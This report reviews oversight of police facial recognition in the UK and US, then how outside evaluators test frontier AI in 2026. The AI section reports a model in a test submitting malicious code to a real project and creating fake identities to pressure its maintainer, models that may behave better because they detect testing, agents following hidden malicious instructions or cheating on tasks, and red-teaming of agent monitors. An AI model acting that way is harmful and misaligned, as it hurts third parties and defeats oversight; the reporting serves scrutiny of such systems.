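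The reactions differed more in emphasis than in substance. Pete Fussey, who had observed the London trials, said that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement and that the inspectors had found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on face recognition, was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". Both are fair readings of the inspectorate's position. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches.

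### Scotland's 2% match rate

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, written with Scotland's police inspectorate, reports that Police Scotland searched 3,813 probe images against the Police National Database in 2023–24. The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 such searches in the same year.

Only about 2% of the Scottish searches produced a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. If that rate applies to the searches of the national database, they produced about 76 matches. Image quality alone does not convincingly explain a gap as wide as 2% to 74%. The Scottish figure probably counts matches that someone accepted, and the other counts searches that returned any candidate. The public can learn very little from a "match rate" unless the force publishing it says which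 of the two it means.

The reviewers found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. This lowers the hit rate, but NPL's test could not detect the effect because its volunteers had good reference photos. It could also create a demographic gap if the cameras in custody suites take worse pictures of people with darker skin. The Scottish police could check for this without running any searches, by comparing the share of unusable photos in each group.

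### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO began its audits with forces that had adopted face recognition early. The first audit, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, covered both live cameras and retrospective searches (ICO, August 2025). In these audits, the ICO checks whether a force handles personal data lawfully. That includes error rates, because data protection law covers accuracy and fairness, but it also includes training, storage periods and record-keeping.

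According to Computer Weekly, the published summary listed the priority of each recommendation and whether it applied to live or retrospective use, but not what the forces had to change. A police representative welcomed the audit as independent assurance of compliance with data protection law. He added that there had been no false alerts in South Wales for several years. This was the force's own claim, though readers could easily think the auditors had confirmed it.

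The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued a few months later on 5 December, shows how much an audit can miss. In it, Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of bias in the Police National Database algorithm only the previous week. She called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

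Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. The ICO had therefore completed and published an audit that included retrospective searches without hearing of a bias that police chiefs knew about. South Wales Police had run 1,727 searches of that database in 2023–24. A regulator's right to demand documents is of limited use if it does not know which documents exist, so before an audit starts, auditors could ask every force and the Home Office for a list of all accuracy tests, including unpublished ones.

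The ICO next audited Essex Police and Leicestershire Police. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes good practice and areas for improvement, and says that all forces should test routinely for bias. The ICO audited retrospective searches in Leicestershire because the force was not using live cameras at the time. The error rates for the live software in Essex came from studies by NPL and the University of Cambridge, which Biometric Update covered alongside the audit. Saying only that the ICO "audited" Essex Police could wrongly suggest that it tested the cameras.

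In August 2026 the ICO summed up its audits of five police forces, which produced 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes its finding that "compliance remains inconsistent overall". Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and better records of where their images came from. They also needed to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

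Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective use. This is worrying because, although live cameras attract more public attention, NPL found much larger demographic gaps in the software for retrospective searches. The known wrongful arrests in the United States also followed retrospective searches.

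On 20 November 2026 the ICO published its audit of the Metropolitan Police, with 29 recommendations. The first five forces averaged about 21 each, but the comparison means little, because a large force with several systems has more to audit and one recommendation may matter more than ten others. The total also doesn't explain why eight of the ten people with false alerts in 2024–25 were Black, which is the force's most pressing demographic question. The ICO could help answer that question by demanding the watchlists and asking the force to start counting the crowds by demographic group.

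In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. The watchdog will fill the largest gap in these reviews if it has to publish error rates by group, but if it only checks compliance, it will mostly repeat work that HMICFRS and the ICO already do.

### What each review measured

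In the table, "errors" means mistakes by the software or by the people who review its results. A missing signature or an untrained user does not count.

| Review | Errors measured? | By group? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on the FBI, 2016 | Reported the FBI's hit rate; found no false positive rate | No | Accuracy testing and privacy |
| DHS OIG on airport departures, 2018 | Yes, match rates from the pilot | Yes, by age and nationality | Whether the system worked at the gate |
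| GAO on border and airport use, 2020 | Reported CBP's test results | No measurement of its own | Privacy, photo capture and monitoring |
| GAO on outside systems, 2021 | No | No | Whether agencies knew what staff used |
| DHS inspector general on airports, 2022 | No | No | Compliance with procedures |
| NYC Department of Investigation, 2022 | No | No | Public disclosures |
| GAO on federal users, 2023 | No | No | Training and policies |
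| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, on searches in 2023–24 | Match rate only | No | Policy and image quality |
| ICO on police forces, 2025–26 | No error rates of its own | No | Data protection compliance |
| DHS inspector general on biometric data, opened February 2026 | Not part of its stated aim | Not part of its stated aim | Collection, sharing and security of data |
| New York police inspector general, November 2026 | No error rate reported | None reported | Supervisor checks on searches |
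| HMICFRS on retrospective searches, November 2026 | No error rate reported | Noted known bias, with no new rates | Use of results, records and safeguards |

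## What made agencies and vendors act on the findings

Most bodies that review police and border face recognition can only recommend changes, and academics and campaigners have even less power. Some of their findings still changed products and policies, but others had little effect for years, even though the people in charge accepted them.

### Naming companies in public

The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns software that guesses a person's sex. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on new versions of the software from the three companies named in that first audit. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

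| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months of it. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the other three a year earlier. This is good circumstantial evidence that publicity sped up the improvement. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start.

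Microsoft's errors fell by about 93% for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and by 92% overall. IBM's fell by 51% for darker-skinned women and 64% overall. The companies may have set out to help darker-skinned women, but a general improvement in accuracy would have produced similar figures. The second test used the same portraits as the first, so it would overstate the progress of any company that had tuned its product to them.

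Retraining a product costs a company much less than giving up customers. In June 2020, IBM told Congress it would stop selling face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. According to Government Technology, both decisions followed years of criticism, but they came soon after the video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. The ACLU had tested Amazon's software almost two years earlier, so the test's error figures had not been enough by themselves to make Amazon act.

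The withdrawals did not affect the main suppliers to British police, which POST lists as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. They also took some of the products that outsiders could test most easily off the police market, since anyone could buy a search from Amazon for a few dollars. Specialist vendors care about their reputation, as Idemia's advertising of its NIST results shows, but academics and campaigners have fewer ways to test their products.

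### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court over two deployments of live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found fault with the force's data protection assessment.

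The third ground concerned bias. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never tried to make sure, either itself or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

The judges did not find that the software was biased, and the evidence could not have shown whether it was. NEC, the vendor, withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court called this understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their own duty. A police witness had pointed to the race and sex of the people who triggered alerts. But the force had deleted the data on everyone else who passed the cameras, so nobody could work out the error rate for any group.

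Two years later, NPL collected the data for Mansfield's test of NEC's software. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police had commissioned the test, which was the kind of check the judges had found missing. The Home Office's *Summary* of the later database test describes that test's purpose as finding any effect on "protected characteristics", the Equality Act's term for race, sex, age and similar attributes. The forces may have had other motives, such as winning public support for wider use, but the judgment is the most likely reason NPL measured differences between groups as well as overall accuracy.

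The ruling took longer to affect other systems. Every force in England and Wales has the same duty, yet the Home Office and police chiefs did not commission NPL's test of the Police National Database software until about three years after the judgment. The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so it requires the police to look for bias and take it seriously but sets no maximum error rate or deadline for publishing the results.

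An American lawsuit produced more specific rules. In June 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. The settlement bars officers from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. These limits address the false corroboration that led to his arrest, but they do not require the software to have equal error rates across groups.

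### The order against Rite Aid

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff acting on false matches confronted customers, sometimes ordered them to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission's order bans Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

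The commission found more false positives in Rite Aid stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. A comparison between stores cannot show whether the algorithm was at fault, because some stores may also have had worse photos or longer lists of suspects. The commission did not have to separate these causes, because its case was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions before and during use. The failings included poor photos and badly trained staff. Rite Aid had also put most of its systems in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, so even equal error rates would have exposed people there to more false accusations.

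The order came three years after the company had stopped using the system. It could deter other retailers, but it was too late to protect the customers staff had already confronted. The commission regulates businesses, so it could not impose a similar ban on a police department that skipped the same precautions.

### How British police chiefs raised a threshold and lowered it again

The history of the Police National Database shows what can happen when an agency pays for a good test and must then act on an unwelcome result. The dates below come mainly from the Home Office's *Summary*, a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament, and documents obtained by Liberty Investigates.

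| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office and police chiefs commission NPL's test |
| March 2024 | NPL shares draft findings of possible bias with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their national council then orders a higher threshold |
| A month after the order | The council reverses the increase after forces complain |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
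| April 2025 | NPL delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) reversed its decision to raise the threshold because the change cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. But it also said that the change badly harmed operations, and that forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

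Like the inspectorate's 74%, these figures count any search that returned somebody, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. The table shows two possibilities for every 100 searches, both assuming that the higher threshold removed all strangers from the results. The first uses NPL's hit rates for clear photos at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90, and the second uses invented rates for poor images.

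| | Clear photos | Poor photos |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at the lower threshold | 99% | 90% |
| Hit rate at the higher threshold | 92% | 30% |
| People searched for who were in the database | 15 | 47 |
| Searches that no longer returned the right person | 1 | 28 |
| Searches that had returned only strangers and now returned nobody | 41 | 14 |

Lowering the threshold again would have restored almost nothing but false leads if the photos were clear, but if they were poor, two-thirds of the lost results would have included the right person and the forces' complaint would be serious. Real police images probably fall in between. The NPCC could have found out by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds. It could also have considered an intermediate threshold of 0.85, at which the software still found 97% of people in NPL's test, with far fewer false positives than at 0.80.

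The police's other defence was that people check every result, and after the test the police reissued their guidance on these checks. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, according to the NPCC documents.

The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that none occurred. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and the inspectorate later found that forces did not always log their searches. Four policy leads at the association of police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

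Pete Fussey, the researcher who had observed the London trials, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Liberty (2025), the campaign group that had supported Bridges's case, objected that the police had kept rolling out a system they knew was biased.

The critics' argument is stronger. The police had a plausible reason to fear losing leads, but they published no evidence that the lost leads were good ones when they reversed the one measure that reduced the algorithm's bias. The organisations that wanted the leads also made the decision, and the people at risk of a false match could not influence it because they did not know about it.

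### Who knew, and when

About 20 months passed between NPL's draft findings and their publication. Police forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, so they probably ran over 400,000 in that time. The Home Office had some reason to wait at first, because draft results can be wrong. The minister also says officials discussed the findings with NPL and the risks with policing experts. Neither point explains why publication took nearly eight months after the final report arrived.

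Meanwhile, other public bodies made decisions without published evidence of the bias. Biometric Update reported that in spring 2025 the police inspectorate recommended that forces search the database before closing an investigation, and told them to make this a rule by June. The recommendation could help solve crimes, but it would also expose more people to an algorithm that the Home Office and police chiefs knew was biased.

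When the ICO finally learned of the bias, it asked the Home Office for urgent clarification. Its statement referred to "historical bias", although police forces were still using the software.

The Home Office's *Summary* said that the department and the police had acted on the findings. It listed the purchase of a new algorithm, the reissued guidance and updated equality assessments, but left out the threshold increase and its reversal. Journalists revealed the increase and reversal days later. The department and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were now using, so outsiders could not know which of NPL's error rates applied.

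The replacement algorithm, from Idemia, is not yet in use for these searches. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026, but in November 2026 it said that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year", so the old software will have stayed in service for more than two years after the first findings. In the same announcement, the Home Office called the new algorithm "without bias", again without mentioning that this depends on the settings.

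Essex Police acted faster, pausing its live cameras within months of the Cambridge study and changing their settings. It could decide this alone because the equipment was its own, whereas dozens of forces share the national database and objected to losing results from it.

### What happens to recommendations

New York City publishes unusually complete figures on whether its police follow official recommendations. The Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) gives the status of 275 recommendations that the inspector general for the police made between 2015 and 2025.

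| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 159 | 57.8% |
| Partially implemented | 27 | 9.8% |
| Accepted in principle | 26 | 9.5% |
| Under consideration | 7 | 2.5% |
| Rejected | 47 | 17.1% |
| No longer applicable | 9 | 3.3% |

The department said in a press release that more than 75% of the recommendations have been "implemented, partially implemented, or accepted in principle". That total includes 26 on which the police agree with the general intent but have not yet done what the inspector general asked. They have fully carried out well under two-thirds of the recommendations.

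These figures cover all police work, from the use of force to social media, so they don't measure how often the police implement recommendations on face recognition. Every recommendation also counts equally. An order to test software on each demographic group would count the same as the written approval process for social media posts, which the police adopted quickly, even though testing would cost more and might produce embarrassing results. The inspector general's review of face recognition searches came out in November 2026, too late for this count.

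GAO usually reports that federal agencies carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. This is somewhat better than New York's rate, but the two are not directly comparable, because New York's count includes advice that is only a few months old, which lowers its rate.

A good overall rate of implementing recommendations can hide a poor rate for those on face recognition. In June 2019, three years after reviewing the FBI's photo searches, GAO told Congress that the bureau had fully implemented one of the six recommendations. The Justice Department and the FBI had taken some action on two others and none on the remaining three.

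### The British plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised new laws on police use of face recognition, after a public consultation that had opened on the day the government published NPL's database results. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing ones. The framework would also cover other public bodies and similar technologies.

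The Home Office says law enforcement technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology, but only in extreme cases where the force had failed to comply with the rules. A statutory code of practice would set detailed standards, and shops and other businesses would have a separate code. In research for the ICO, 53% of people named accuracy as one of the most important factors in regulating police use, and 33% named safeguards against bias.

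An independent testing requirement would have made little difference to the database case, because NPL had already done the testing. But the police and the Home Office did not have to tell regulators and the public about the results, and no one other than the users decided which threshold was acceptable. The announcement does not say when the police would have to publish test results or who would approve their settings.

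William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but raised a similar concern. After the database results came out, he had said that oversight depends on the timely publication of research. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will determine whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards Parliament will put in the law itself rather than in the code.

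Webster also wants to know whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise to carry out audits and enforce the rules. The government has already spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, but it has not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill that is supposed to create the watchdog.

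## How outsiders evaluate frontier AI systems in 2026

Companies that build frontier AI test their own models before release and publish reports on the risks. Outsiders check part of this work by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Some now also examine whether a company follows its own safety rules. Most outside evaluation is done by agreement with the company, which can therefore set conditions on what evaluators see and publish.

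### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which also runs the vendor tests of face recognition. Gray Swan is a private security company. The table gives their usual arrangements.

| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | Gray Swan |
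|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors; AI companies supply free use of their models | British taxpayers | US taxpayers | Customers, including AI companies |
| Who chooses the questions | METR, within what the company agrees to | The institute | The US government | Gray Swan, for its public tracker |
| Access | Varies, up to internal data and staff interviews | Models before release, by agreement | Models before release, by agreement; any model the public can download | Models it can run itself |
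| Publication | Its own conclusions, but a company may redact confidential evidence | Its own findings, without confidential details | Selected findings | Its own results |
| After a bad result | Public criticism | Advice to the company and ministers | Advice to the company and officials | Bad publicity for the model |

None of the four has a general power to stop a release.

METR is a large organisation for this small field. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it says these companies have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter use of their models.

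### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, a company's systems could improve faster than anyone can check them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

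METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it analysed Anthropic's records and did not test the models itself.

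Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
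|---|---|
| Main analysis of the benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR said most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a fairer summary of the benchmark evidence. At the bottom of that range there is hardly any acceleration. The confidence in "about twice" therefore comes partly from other evidence, much of which the public cannot see.

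METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the increase in the speed of progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the contributions add up, a doubling of speed would mean that AI now contributes about 0.8 of a year's progress at the old rate every year. The same 80% share would be 0.24 of a year if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and 1.6 years if it were three times as fast.

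Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and it may not work.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

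Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential material that might help other companies develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is serious because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help cause the acceleration that METR was there to measure. But Anthropic would also lose its lead if the method were public, so readers cannot tell how far each redaction protects the public and how far it protects the company.

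An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least say whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026 it gave no such endorsement, but recorded Anthropic's reason and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which could have given it a reason to be lenient. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust METR, but they do not let anyone redo the analysis. That would require a second evaluator with the same access, which Anthropic would also have to approve.

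### What happens after a critical review

METR has criticised Anthropic in public several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February assessment of the risks from automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

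The next dispute was over how Anthropic reported an estimate. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. The public wording was literally consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined something well short of two, and only someone with the private version could have noticed this.

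In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, but Anthropic did not concede METR's point about the July models.

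Some reviews find faults that a company can simply fix. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. They spent another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, and new vulnerabilities were found at both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

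### Government institutes and a private tester

Government funding lets the UK AI Security Institute do research without charging the companies, and it publishes that research. It also had to publish an account of its own failure in a July 2026 cybersecurity test, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It describes its investigations in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and, according to Bot Mutiny, says they have found no evidence of real-world harm.

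The institute then replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models detecting the test, and that part would not carry over to real use.

Incidents like this affect evaluators as well as developers. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes new security requirements that Anthropic has imposed on outside testers. Such rules are sensible when a test can damage someone else's software, but they also give the developer more say over who can test its models.

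CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary too, but it does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI ran the Chinese company's models on its own servers. Agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI chose the tests and published the result without asking DeepSeek. But CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, so readers have reason to want others to repeat the tests.

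Gray Swan needs even less cooperation, because it can test models as any customer would. Its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Any such ranking depends on which tasks the tester picks, so two models with similar scores might switch places if the tasks were different. The company also sells security services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need them, and perhaps also in not offending its customers.

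### What the law requires

The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require an outsider to do the evaluation. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

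The second exception matters because there are few qualified evaluators. But a company that uses it must consider the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. A bad result can have legal consequences, because the Commission can order companies to restrict or withdraw a model and, since August 2026, can fine them.

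California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that none were. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 followed that report, but it relies more on trusting developers' disclosures than on verifying them.

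New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Like California's law, it does not require an independent audit.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure without auditing to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts when nobody could check them. The comparison doesn't quite fit California, where a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. But someone still has to discover that the statement is false, and METR needed a private document to question one figure.

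### Proposals for more outside testing

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the terms amounted to telling companies to "police yourselves".

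Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further than the other evaluation agreements described here by announcing "employee-like access" for METR. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require some redactions. Most of METR's eleven-week assessment took place before this arrangement began, so it is too early to judge what METR will learn from the additional access.

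Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require parts of this outside evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in every frontier company. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside evaluation would then become part of enforcement, because nobody can enforce the waiting period without knowing which models a company uses internally.

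The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in the federal framework OpenAI proposed earlier in 2026 cannot block a release. Eight days after OpenAI published the framework, Anthropic proposed a scheme modelled on US aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. This is the most important difference between the two plans, because without such a power a company under commercial pressure can publish a critical report and release the model anyway.

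Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", without specifying who decides when that is. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. A safety group quoted in The Next Web's report on the signing thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power.

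An "independent audit" can mean anything from a few days of testing to permanent access, so promises of one are hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Higher levels require deeper access and checks on the organisation as a whole. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously and could detect deception by the company.

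The institute says the lowest level roughly matches the best current practice. It considers the second a near-term goal for the leading companies and the highest a long-term aim, because some of the methods the highest level requires don't exist yet. These labels would help readers see how much confidence an audit can support, provided that whoever assigns the level doesn't work for the company being audited.

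In *send them in*, Leicht favours permanent oversight of each lab as an organisation. Labs make many of the decisions that create risk, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test. An outsider who reads a lab's internal messages and logs may learn of such a decision in time to object.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

The METR assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or half a person-year, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. The money is negligible for a large AI company, but few people can do the work. Placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, all of whom those companies might also want to hire. Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

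Paying for evaluations is also a problem for governments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year. Mandatory audits could burden smaller developers, which is one reason California applies its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies have a stronger case on secrecy, because every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

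*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) still argues for publishing much more. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI remain too vague to verify. She therefore wants evaluators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. This supports her argument, but it also shows that an evaluator can't be this transparent if the company decides what to redact.

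Critics who speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulation to its own advantage, worry about different dangers. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's November plan. Rules written with the leading companies could make it harder for others to compete with them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the need for regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it called for a slower one. Both points are reasons for someone other than the companies to write the requirements, but neither shows that outside testing is a bad idea.

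The other danger is that evaluators become too close to the companies they check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet these criteria, but it also has a joint business group with Anthropic that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models.

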